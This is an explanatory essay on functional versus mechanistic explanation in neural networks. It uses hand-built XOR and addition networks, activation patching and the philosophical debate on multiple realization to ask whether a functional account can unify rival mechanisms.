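# Functional and mechanistic explanation in neural networks, and whether one functional account can unify rival mechanisms

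## One function, many ways to compute it

Neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers, learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A functional explanation describes what a network, or a part of one, computes and what role that computation plays. A mechanistic explanation describes what each part does and how the organization of the parts produces the behaviour. The same functional explanation can fit different mechanisms, because quite different internal workings can produce identical outputs, a possibility that philosophers call multiple realization. This complicates mechanistic interpretability, the research that reverse-engineers the internal computations of trained networks. Researchers in that field want to know how a network arrives at its outputs, and they sometimes end up with several incompatible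 accounts.

### Inside a trained network

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total to produce its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next, until the last layer produces the output. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations change with each input.

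Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Engineers choose the examples and the adjustment procedure, but not the method the network ends up using to solve the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

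Language models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and they also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in that sequence. For each position, a head scores other positions by relevance, combines their information in proportion to the scores, and adds the result to what the current position already holds. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention heads mostly move information between positions, while blocks of ordinary neurons transform it within each position. Every component adds its output to a running total that passes up through the layers, so a researcher can examine what a single attention head contributed and remove that contribution.

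A neural network can be drawn as a large graph, with its components as points and the flow of information between them as arrows. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads together continue a repeated pattern. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of a text that mentions a cat that sat on a mat and then begins a new sentence with "The cat". One of the heads matches the second "cat" to the first, picks up the word that followed the first, and raises the probability of "sat".

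Identifying a circuit shows only where a computation happens. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), a complete mechanistic explanation also needs the "what", the algorithm that the circuit runs. An algorithm here is a sequence of steps, with intermediate results, that computes a function.

### Exclusive-or, computed twice

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a simple example. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One formula for it is "(a or b) and not (a and b)". Another is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

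A network of three neurons can compute either formula, with weights set by hand. Suppose each neuron has activation 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Most neurons in real networks have graded activations, but that doesn't affect the argument here. In the first network, neuron *p* is 1 when *a* + *b* exceeds 0.5, so it computes "a or b". Neuron *q* is 1 when *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5, so it computes "a and b". The output neuron is 1 when *p* − *q* exceeds 0.5. In the second network, neuron *r* is 1 when *a* − *b* exceeds 0.5, neuron *s* is 1 when *b* − *a* exceeds 0.5, and the output neuron is 1 when *r* + *s* exceeds 0.5. The two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their weights and thresholds.

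| Input (a, b) | p: a or b | q: a and b | Output of first network | r: a and not b | s: b and not a | Output of second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns agree in every row, but the intermediate values differ. The difference is clearest for the input (1, 1), where *p* and *q* are both 1 while *r* and *s* are both 0. No pairing of neurons across the two networks removes this mismatch.

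Relabelling the values does not help either, because the two networks group the four inputs differently before producing the same result. The first network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same intermediate values. In effect, it counts the ones and checks that the count is exactly one. The second network gives those two inputs different intermediate values, but gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same ones.

XOR has many more formulas than these two. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 that use only "and", "or" and "not" and nest no more than three levels deep.

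The two networks compute the same input-output function on the four inputs in the table, but they can disagree on other inputs. For example, when the input is (0.6, 0.6), the sum in the first network is 1.2, so *p* is 1, *q* is 0, and the output is 1. In the second network, the difference is 0, so the output is 0. Whether two networks compute the same function therefore depends on which inputs are considered and what counts as the output. Two language models might agree on which word is most likely to come next but assign it different probabilities. A researcher can write out the whole table for XOR, but any test of a language model covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. When someone says that two language models behave the same, they nearly always mean that the models behaved the same on the inputs somebody tried.

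### Marr's three levels

This section draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels at which one can study an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps turn one into the other. The implementation level concerns how the system physically carries out those steps.

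In the example, the output column of the truth table belongs to the computational level, although Marr also wanted that level to explain why the function is computed, which a truth table does not do. The two formulas are two algorithms. The weights and thresholds belong to the implementation, which can vary while the algorithm stays the same; doubling every weight and threshold in the first network leaves the values of *p*, *q* and the output unchanged. Strictly speaking, a neural network's physical implementation is a computer chip, but interpretability researchers usually treat the weights and activations as the bottom level.

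Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, lay out the field in this way, with the weights at one extreme, the input-output function at the other and the algorithmic level in between. They define a model's behaviour as its function from inputs to outputs, and represent it as a causal model with two variables, an input that causes an output. An algorithm adds variables between the two. They also point out that, unlike with brains, researchers in one sense already have all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, since they can read every weight and compute every activation. But researchers still lack a description at a level that a person can understand. Millière and Buckner likewise place the target of mechanistic interpretability at Marr's algorithmic level.

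The person describing a network at that level partly chooses how much detail to include. "Count the ones and check that the count is one" fairly summarizes the first XOR network, and so does the formula with "or" and "and", which has more steps. Someone who wants to say that two networks run the same algorithm has to choose how detailed the description should be first.

### Testing a claim about the inside

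Since outputs alone cannot separate the two XOR networks, a researcher has to change something inside them. The simplest way is ablation, which means disabling a neuron or a group of neurons and seeing how the behaviour changes. If *q* is stuck at 0 in the first network, the output becomes "a or b", which is wrong only on (1, 1). If *s* is stuck at 0 in the second, the network fails on (0, 1) instead.

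Ablation can also test whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues remove every neuron and connection outside the circuit and check whether what remains still computes XOR.

Ablating part of a network shows that the part matters, but it is much weaker evidence about what the part represents. Millière and Buckner explain that this problem grows in larger networks, where a single neuron often helps encode several unrelated concepts and a single concept is spread over many neurons. Knocking out one neuron then disturbs several concepts at once, so a drop in performance is hard to trace to any one of them.

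The interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is a more informative experiment. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with the values they take on a second input, the source. Everything downstream then runs as usual. The researcher can test a hypothesis about what those activations represent by checking whether it correctly predicts the new output.

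*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard worked example. A network adds three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, and the hypothesis is that it computes *x* + *y* at some internal location and then adds *z*. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the correct answer is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the location holds *x* + *y*, replacing its activations in the base run with those from the source run changes its value to 4 + 5 = 9. The network should then add the 3 from the base and output 12, which is not the correct answer for either input.

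Suppose that the network does output 12. This result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits two others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), a study of the language model GPT-2 small on this same task, considers that a given layer may have summed none of the numbers, all three of them, or any one of the three possible pairs. If the location held *y* + *z*, the swap would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, and the network would add 1 to get 12 again. The pair *x* + *z* gives 10 + 2, also 12. The three pairs give the same output because each source number is larger than its base counterpart by the same amount, 3. With (2, 4, 9) as the source, the predictions differ, with 9 for *x* + *y*, 14 for *y* + *z* and 13 for *x* + *z*. Geiger and colleagues therefore ask for a match on every pair of base and source inputs.

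The same kind of swap distinguishes the two XOR networks. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). In the first network, *p* and *q* have the same values on both inputs, so replacing either with its source value leaves the output at 1. In the second network, replacing *s* with its source value leaves *r* and *s* both at 0, so the output drops from 1 to 0.

The same procedure applies to language models, which have more places to intervene. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run a model on a prompt about the capital of France and store the activations. They then run it on the matching prompt about Germany, replacing one component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Berlin", that component carries information that affects the answer. Researchers can repeat this for many components to map candidate circuits. The replacement can be very small.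 One example in the documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, changes three numbers at a single token in a single layer.

Both methods need a hypothesis to test. A swap can refute the claim that a particular location holds *x* + *y*, but if the claim passes the test, so does every other hypothesis that makes the same predictions. The number of such hypotheses is an empirical question. For one of the tiny XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, tens of thousands of explanations passed.

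### The two questions

Suppose two researchers have each taken apart a network that computes XOR. One reports that the network counts the ones, and the other that it checks separately for each way the inputs can differ. They may have studied the same network or two different ones. A third person points out that in either case the network detects whether exactly one input is 1. This functional account is true whatever the mechanism, and it is shorter than either report. To unify explanations that disagree about mechanism, it would have to explain together the cases that had separate accounts before, but it may only restate the output column of the XOR truth table.

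Finding the mechanism can still matter even if the function does not determine it. Either XOR network will do for a person who needs only the right output on four known inputs. But the two networks give different outputs at (0.6, 0.6), which can't be seen from the table of those four outputs. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about large models. Two models may match on every test while one relies on features that carry over to new situations and the other on a shortcut that does not. This is a reason to look for the mechanism, but it is less clear whether the search can identify it when many explanations of a single network pass the accepted tests for explanations.

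## What a functional explanation and a mechanistic explanation each claim

Suppose a small network receives the numbers 14 and 17 and outputs 31, and someone explains this with "it outputs 31 because it adds". This explanation is functional because it leaves out how the network reaches the answer. But philosophers use "functional explanation" for several kinds of claim, and the sentence could express any of them. It could name the mathematical function the network computes, be shorthand for an analysis that breaks adding into simpler abilities, or mean that some part of the network is there in order to add. One of these claims can be true of a network while another is false.

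### Naming the function

A function-theoretic explanation claims that a system computes a particular mathematical function, a rule that pairs each input with exactly one output. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, finds such explanations throughout cognitive science. In one theory of reaching, for example, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's, which gives the distance and direction the hand has to move. In another theory, desert ants keep track of the straight line back to their nest throughout a winding search for food.

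Egan defines computing by a mapping from a system's physical states to numbers. A system computes addition if entering the states that stand for *n* and *m* always causes it to enter the state that stands for *n* + *m*. In the small network, the activations of the input neurons stand for 14 and 17, and those of the output neurons stand for 31. The definition does not restrict the steps between input and output.

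A functional explanation has to name the function a system computes and show why computing it helps the system in its normal surroundings. Egan's example is a theory of how people see the shape of a moving object. According to the theory, the visual system takes three views of four points on the object and computes the only rigid arrangement of the points that fits all three views. This works because most objects keep their shape as they move. If most objects bent and stretched, the computation would be of little use.

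### Splitting an ability into simpler ones

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins described a strategy for explaining a complex capacity by breaking it into simpler ones. For example, an assembly line can build a car, although no single worker can, because each worker does one simple job and the jobs follow in the right order.

The way most people learn to add can be broken down into simpler abilities. To add 14 and 17, they add the units to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1, and then add 1 + 1 + 1 to get 3 in the tens column. Anyone who can add single digits and carry can add numbers of any length. If "the network adds" is short for an analysis like this, it is a claim about steps inside the network, and it is false of a network that gets 31 some other way. The analysis also has to end in abilities simpler than the one it started from, since "the network adds because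 it has the ability to add" explains nothing.

For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to the capacity being analysed. This depends on which capacity the researcher chose, but not on how the part came to be there. Egan distinguishes her account from his, but notes that an analysis like his can use hers. For example, the step "add two single digits" in such an analysis names a mathematical function.

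### Saying what a part is for

People also say that the heart is for pumping blood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a telic explanation, one that refers to a thing's purpose instead of a chain of causes. Many philosophers ground the purposes of organs in natural selection. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so helped them survive. A neural network has no such ancestors, but training can take the place of selection. If a neuron signals when to carry a digit, and training gave it its present weights because carrying reduced errors, then on this view the neuron is for carrying.

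Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also treats deep networks (those with many layers) as mechanisms with purposes. He points out that their parts take on specialized roles during training, often ones the designers did not foresee. But he bases the purpose of the whole network partly on the fact that people design computing systems to compute.

The finished weights alone cannot establish what training favoured, because that depends on the network's past. For example, a neuron may help with carrying only because its random starting weights happened to suit the job.

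Three imaginary networks illustrate the differences between these claims. All three correctly add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Network A learned to add digit by digit and carry. Network B learned all 10,000 answers and looks up the one it needs. Network C has the same weights as A, but an engineer worked them out on paper.

| Claim | A: trained, carries | B: trained, looks up answers | C: weights of A, set by hand |
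|---|---|---|---|
| The network computes addition | True | True | True |
| It adds the digits and carries | True | False | True |
| It has a part that is for carrying, because training favoured carrying | True | False | False |

C may still have a part whose purpose is carrying, but that purpose would come from the engineer's intentions. Only the claim about digits and carrying is about how a network reaches its answer now.

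### Does "it adds" only restate the behaviour?

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who defend mechanistic explanation, distinguish models that explain a phenomenon from models that merely describe it, sometimes in precise mathematical terms. By that standard, "it adds" looks like a description, because it summarizes the table of sums that needed explaining. Millière and Buckner make a similar complaint about debates over language models. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for attempts to settle what a model can do by pointing out that it only predicts the next token or only multiplies matrices (grids of numbers).

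Egan replies that recognizing a familiar function makes sense of input-output pairs that would otherwise look unrelated. Mathematicians understood addition long before anyone found it in a brain or a network, so a researcher who recognizes it there knows, for example, that the order of the inputs makes no difference and what the output should be for untried pairs.

Egan also denies that a function-theoretic explanation merely describes a regularity. The planets move as Kepler's laws describe without computing those laws, whereas the brain, if the theory of reaching is right, computes a subtraction, and the hand gets to the cup as a result. This reply depends on an account of computing that doesn't count the planets as computing Kepler's laws. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that no such account exists, because every physical system computes every function under some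 mapping. Egan accepts that her distinction would fail if they were right, and refers to published responses to them.

How serious the charge is depends on the question. "It adds" is informative if someone asks why the network output 31. It rules out that the network multiplies or gives the same answer to everything, and it implies that 14 and 18 would have produced 32. But it is empty as an answer to how the network adds. Most of Egan's examples avoid this problem because the ability being explained is different from the function that explains it. For example, people grasp cups by subtracting vectors. In an adding network, the ability and the function are the same, so the charge is strongest there.

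A whole language model computes a function from text to probabilities for the next token, but mathematicians had no name for that function beforehand. Egan acknowledges that researchers sometimes revise a hypothesis until they can specify the function only in terms of the task itself, as happened with a 1980 model of how people parse sentences. Such an explanation can still be true, but it loses the advantage of citing a familiar function. Her account therefore suits small networks with mathematical tasks, and perhaps parts of large ones, better than it suits a whole language model.

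### Parts, activities and organization

A mechanistic explanation describes how a system does something, such as how it adds. Rabiza draws on an influential account from 2000 by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver, in which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organized so that they produce a phenomenon, from starting conditions to an end point. In the first XOR network described earlier, the entities are the neurons, and their activities are adding up inputs and comparing the total with a threshold. Their organization matters because neuron *p* pushes the output neuron towards 1 and neuron *q* pushes it towards 0, so the network would no longer compute XOR if their connections were swapped. The process starts when the inputs arrive and ends when the output neuron takes its value.

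Researchers usually have to discover a mechanism's parts. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how biologists do this and argue that people who study neural networks should do the same. They divide the work into three tasks: breaking a phenomenon down into smaller functions (decomposition), assigning these functions to particular parts (localization), and rebuilding the system from what researchers have learned (recomposition).

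Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues first generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and used these to sort the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families that respond to similar things, such as lines or curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors and found a circuit in which neurons that respond to simple edges feed neurons that respond to lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors.

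The neurons might still have responded to particular curved objects and not to curves in general. To check, the team showed the network artificial curves and found that changing their fill or colour did not change the neurons' responses. One team member then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same scheme, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals.

This last experiment shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce similar responses. It cannot show on its own that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because two networks can produce the same outputs but differ inside, as the XOR networks do. The connections the team traced in InceptionV1 are stronger evidence that it uses the algorithm.

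### What counts as a part

Tracing connections identifies many possible components, some of which may be irrelevant to the phenomenon. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability to tell which ones belong to the mechanism. Something is a component if changing it changes what the whole system does, and changing what the whole system does also changes it.

Network A's carrying neuron passes the test in both directions. If a researcher holds the neuron at 0, the network loses the carried digit and answers 21 instead of 31. If the researcher leaves the neuron alone and changes the sum to 14 + 15, the neuron goes from 1 to 0 because there is nothing to carry. The computer's power supply passes only half of the test, because cutting the power stops the addition but changing the sum doesn't affect the supply. A neuron that copied the carrying neuron but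 sent its signal nowhere would pass only the other half, because it would change with the sum but silencing it would have no effect.

Interpretability researchers sometimes test whether a network's activations contain some piece of information without testing whether the network uses it. In probing, they train a separate program to read the information from the activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Ablation and activation patching test whether the network uses the information. They can miss a part that the network does use, though, because silencing it may change nothing if another part takes over its work.

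Kaplan and Craver (2011) also require a model's variables to correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organizational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables to correspond to causal relations between the parts. The formula "(a or b) and not (a and b)" meets this condition in the first XOR network, where *p* carries the value of "a or b" and *q* carries the value of "a and b". The formula predicts the second network's outputs equally well, but that network has no neuron for either expression. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the formula explains the first network but only describes the second.

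Egan thinks the demand is too strict, and her best example comes from the control of eye movements. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the current position of the eyes. In one well-supported model, a network in the brainstem does this by adding up signals about eye velocity, which amounts to mathematical integration. Any unit in this network can receive the signals, and only the state of the whole network represents eye position. The model therefore has a variable, eye position, that corresponds to no part of the mechanism, although researchers know a lot about how the mechanism works.

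Kaplan replied to Egan in correspondence that only some of the variables have to correspond to parts, which would allow partial explanations. Patterns of activity could also count as parts, and many interpretability researchers already treat them that way. Rabiza describes a study in which the AI company Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 "features", each a combination of neuron activations that responds to something recognizable, such as legal language or Hebrew text.

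Egan objects that if the demand no longer mentions components and their interactions, it requires only that some hardware carries out the computation, which nobody disputes. The features in Anthropic's study meet more than this weak requirement. Researchers could activate particular features with predictable effects on the model's output, which is some reason to count them as parts by Craver's test, even though they share neurons.

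### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an explanation of a neural network counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger product around it. A chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, outside tools and a method for choosing among likely tokens. If it answers 31 because it sent the sum to a calculator program, the network's internal arithmetic doesn't explain the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the model-level condition as an accident of the field's history, and they see room for a separate study of whole systems.

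An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. Suppose someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation has the right form, with one event causing the next, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. An explanation of a neural network would fail in the same way if it cited a feature that was only an artefact of the researcher's method.

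A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "This cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but leaves out the steps. "This rod expanded because metals expand when heated" also leaves them out, citing only a general law. A causal-mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion is that heat makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and makes the rod longer.

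An explanation is falsifiable if some experiment could show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as an empirical science in which researchers make conjectures and try to refute them. The claim that one location in a network holds *x* + *y* is falsifiable because an interchange intervention can refute it.

On this definition, "it outputs 31 because it adds" is not yet mechanistic interpretability because the explanation has no steps, though it is falsifiable and can be about the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also requires its intermediate values to closely match the network's activations at each layer. The digit-and-carry account of addition is behaviourally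 but not explanatorily faithful to the network that looks up its answers.

### Why look for the mechanism of a whole network?

Explanations that meet such standards take a lot of work, but others are easier to produce. The tool LIME, for example, estimates which features of an input mattered most for one classification. Other tools identify which changes to an input would have changed the decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these tools are useful, but argue that they do not help people understand how the system works as a whole, which people would need to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

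Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. A tool that highlights the important parts of the image would mark the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a system with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

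Kästner and Crook also consider several objections. One is that GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters (its weights and other adjustable numbers), far too many for anyone to inspect one at a time. They answer that researchers look for patterns, which may each involve many parameters and recur throughout the network. Another objection is that companies release new models faster than anyone can analyze them. Kästner and Crook reply that findings about one model may carry over to others, since systems that perform a complex task efficiently should tend to converge on similar internal solutions. They support this prediction mainly with theoretical arguments. They also concede that the work may be worth doing only where a great deal is at stake, and that it will not let researchers predict every effect of using a model in society.

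### A sketch and its completion

Kästner and Crook describe their aim as a mechanistic explanation of a network's "functional organization", which suggests that the two kinds of explanation need not compete. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, meaning mechanistic explanations that leave out some structural details. On their view, filling in those details turns a functional analysis into a full mechanistic explanation.

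This fits Cummins's kind of analysis well. Claiming that a network adds the digits and carries implies that something in the network carries, and researchers can look for it. This is a poorer fit for the bare claim that the network computes addition, which is equally true of a network that carries and one that looks up its answers, and so gives no outline of the parts to fill in.

Rabiza applies the idea to deep networks. Strict mechanists require an explanation to include every causally relevant part, with no gaps or placeholders. Explanations of deep networks seem unable to meet this standard, because a deep network is usually an abstract specification that a computer simulates with operations on grids of numbers, and its "neurons" are not separate physical objects. Rabiza concludes that functional analyses of deep networks are mechanism sketches, and that these are good enough for most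 research on explaining AI.

Rabiza allows researchers to leave out details of the physical hardware, but "it adds" leaves out the weights, the activations and the algorithm, which are what mechanistic interpretability looks for. An explanation that is only a sketch of the hardware can still be complete in these other details. For example, the account of the curve detectors leaves out everything about the chips that ran InceptionV1 but includes the parts of the circuit and their connections.

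Egan is willing to call function-theoretic explanations sketches, but she denies that they explain only because someone may later fill in the parts. She argues that they distinguish correct results from mistakes, which no description of the parts does. For example, a person's hand may overshoot a cup because the brain miscalculated the direction and distance. A physical description of the brain can show which state followed which, but "miscalculated" makes sense only given the function the brain was supposed to compute. The autonomy this gives functional explanations is limited, since Egan insists that a full explanation of cognition also requires an account of the neural mechanism.

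The argument applies to networks too. A network might add correctly up to 99 but drop the leading digit of larger sums, so that 60 and 70 give 30. One researcher may describe it as an adder that makes mistakes on large sums. Another may say it correctly computes the remainder when the sum is divided by 100. The weights are the same under both descriptions, so Egan is right that the weights alone do not determine what counts as a mistake. The awkward consequence is that something outside the network has to determine it, such as the answers its trainers rewarded or the use people make of it.

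Mechanistic explanations depend on functional descriptions in another way, because researchers have to say what a circuit does before they can decide which components belong to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms is misleading, since the search for a mechanism typically starts with a description of the behaviour that needs explaining. Rabiza makes the stronger claim that the phenomenon a mechanism produces is part of what identifies it. A language model that completes "14 + 17 =" is both doing arithmetic and continuing a text in a plausible format. A researcher who wants to explain the arithmetic will look for whatever changes when the numbers change, while one who wants to explain the format may find quite different components.

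Behaviour can also help decide between mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which may be characteristic of a particular algorithm. For example, a network that adds digit by digit with a faulty carrying step would get 14 + 17 wrong and 14 + 15 right. If a network had instead learned a list of answers imperfectly, we would not particularly expect its errors to fall on sums that involve carrying.

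### Does more detail always help?

Egan rejects the idea that every added detail improves an explanation, which may seem to follow if functional explanations are unfinished mechanistic ones. In Egan's example, "Someone started it deliberately" can explain a forest fire without mentioning the wind or the chemistry of burning wood. A fire scientist would want those details, but a detective might not.

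Neural networks are an extreme case because their complete details are already available. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write down an entire language model as a single mathematical function, with every operation in every layer, without explaining why the model behaves as it does in any particular situation. The curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 involves about 50,000 parameters. Reading all of them would give someone more information than reading the few sentences in which Olah and colleagues described the algorithm, but probably less understanding.

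Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation to compression. A good explanation is shorter than the data it accounts for because it uses regularities in them, whereas a maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise. They add that brevity is not enough, since a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. The right scale depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more exact one.

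Mechanists ask only for causally relevant details, so this conflicts with their demand for completeness less than it seems to. Which details are relevant depends on what is being explained. In the first XOR network, for example, the overall scale of the weights and thresholds is irrelevant. The exact position of a threshold is also irrelevant as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, so neuron *q* behaves the same whether its threshold is 1.1 or 1.5. But the input (0.6, 0.6) sums to 1.2, which switches *q* on only at the lower threshold and changes the network's output from 1 to 0. The exact threshold is therefore relevant to explaining what the network does with such inputs.

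## Multiple realization: the same function in different networks

When researchers report several mechanisms for one function, they may have found different things. Two separate networks may compute the function in different ways, as the two XOR networks do. A single network may contain two redundant groups of neurons, either of which can compute the function when the other is missing. Or two people may have described the same mechanism differently. For example, "it counts the ones" and "(a or b) and not (a and b)" are both true of the first XOR network.

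Two descriptions of one mechanism can both be correct. If a network has redundant components, researchers may disagree about which ones to credit. If separate networks use different mechanisms, each mechanism can be the right explanation of its own network, and the question is whether anything more general explains both. Philosophers have debated that question since the 1960s, mostly in connection with minds.

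### From octopus pain to the autonomy of psychology

In the 1950s, some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, much as water is identical to H2O. Putnam objected in 1967 that animals with very different nervous systems seem to feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in roughly this form:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize the same mental kind, at least in some cases.
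2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. Putnam supported the first premise by pointing to the range of animals that seem to feel pain, from mammals to octopuses. He needed only one good example, because the theory he opposed covered every kind of mental state.

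In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. He took reducing psychology to physics to mean deriving psychological laws from physical ones, which requires "bridge laws" that equate each psychological kind with a physical kind. If many physical kinds realize pain, the physical side of its bridge law has to be a list of alternatives, such as a state of a human brain, a state of an octopus brain, or a state of a robot. Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would appear in any law of physics. He concluded that psychology does not reduce to physics, even though every psychological event is a physical event.

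Zenon Pylyshyn added in 1984 that lower-level descriptions miss real patterns. Suppose a pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be another 1. A description of nerve signals and muscle contractions covers only one way of learning the number, noticing the accident and pressing the keys, so it misses what all such callers have in common. Similarly, both XOR networks output 1 exactly when their inputs differ, but someone who listed each network's weights might never notice this.

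David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that identity claims are relative to a domain. The winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next, and pain can likewise be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim later argued for "local reductions", one for each type of physical structure. For example, temperature is a textbook case of reduction in physics, even though it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas and something else in a solid or a plasma. By the same reasoning, a separate mechanistic explanation of each XOR network may be all the explanation anyone needs.

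Even if Fodor is right, people often draw too strong a conclusion from his argument. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that multiple realization supports only the ontological autonomy of psychology, which means that its kinds are not identical to physical kinds. It does not support methodological autonomy, which means that psychologists can and must study the mind independently of how the brain realizes it. In their example, people can play chess with carved pieces or with coconuts, so no physical shape makes something a pawn. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching can still learn a lot from the row of identical pieces at the front. Similarly, a network's activations can be evidence of what it computes even if another network computes the same thing differently.

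### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro raised a different objection in "Multiple Realizations" (2000). He argued that two things are different realizations of a function only if they perform it in different ways, but then they may share little beyond the function itself. His example was corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove corks in the same way, and so do a steel one and an aluminium one, if all that matters is that both metals are rigid. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings do work differently, but little is true of both except that they remove corks, which follows from calling them corkscrews.

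Doubling every weight and threshold in the first XOR network doesn't change how it computes the function, just as changing a corkscrew's colour doesn't change how it removes a cork. The difference between counting the ones and checking separately for each mismatch does matter. The only things these two networks obviously share are the truth table and whatever follows from it, such as the fact that swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged. The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a functional account will unify the two.

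The dilemma is weaker if networks that differ in some important steps share others. An account of the shared steps would be more informative than the truth table. Pylyshyn's example also suggests that some functional generalizations are informative, since it isn't true by definition that the pedestrian will dial another 1. Whether trained networks share anything similar is an empirical question.

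Thomas Polger and Shapiro developed the objection in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They argue that two systems realize a function in different ways only if they do the same thing, the relevant differences lie in how they do it, and those differences go beyond the ordinary variation among things of that kind. Many supposed examples fail this test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one in which researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, apparently through a different mechanism. But they saw much less well than ordinary ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Critics can therefore question both whether the function was the same and whether the mechanism was different.

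### Which output counts

Whether two systems do the same thing depends partly on the observer. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, consider two configurations of a spinal circuit, one that bends the elbow by 43 degrees and one that bends it by 47. The two configurations do the same thing if an observer takes the output to be the size of the movement, give or take a few degrees, but not if the observer takes it to be the timing of the signals to the muscles.

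The level of detail also affects what counts as a difference in structure. Paclet and Duprat discuss a neuron with four inputs. In one version, each input is strong enough to make the neuron fire on its own, and in another, only certain combinations are. Both versions have the same four input neurons, so their structures differ only if the description includes connection strengths.

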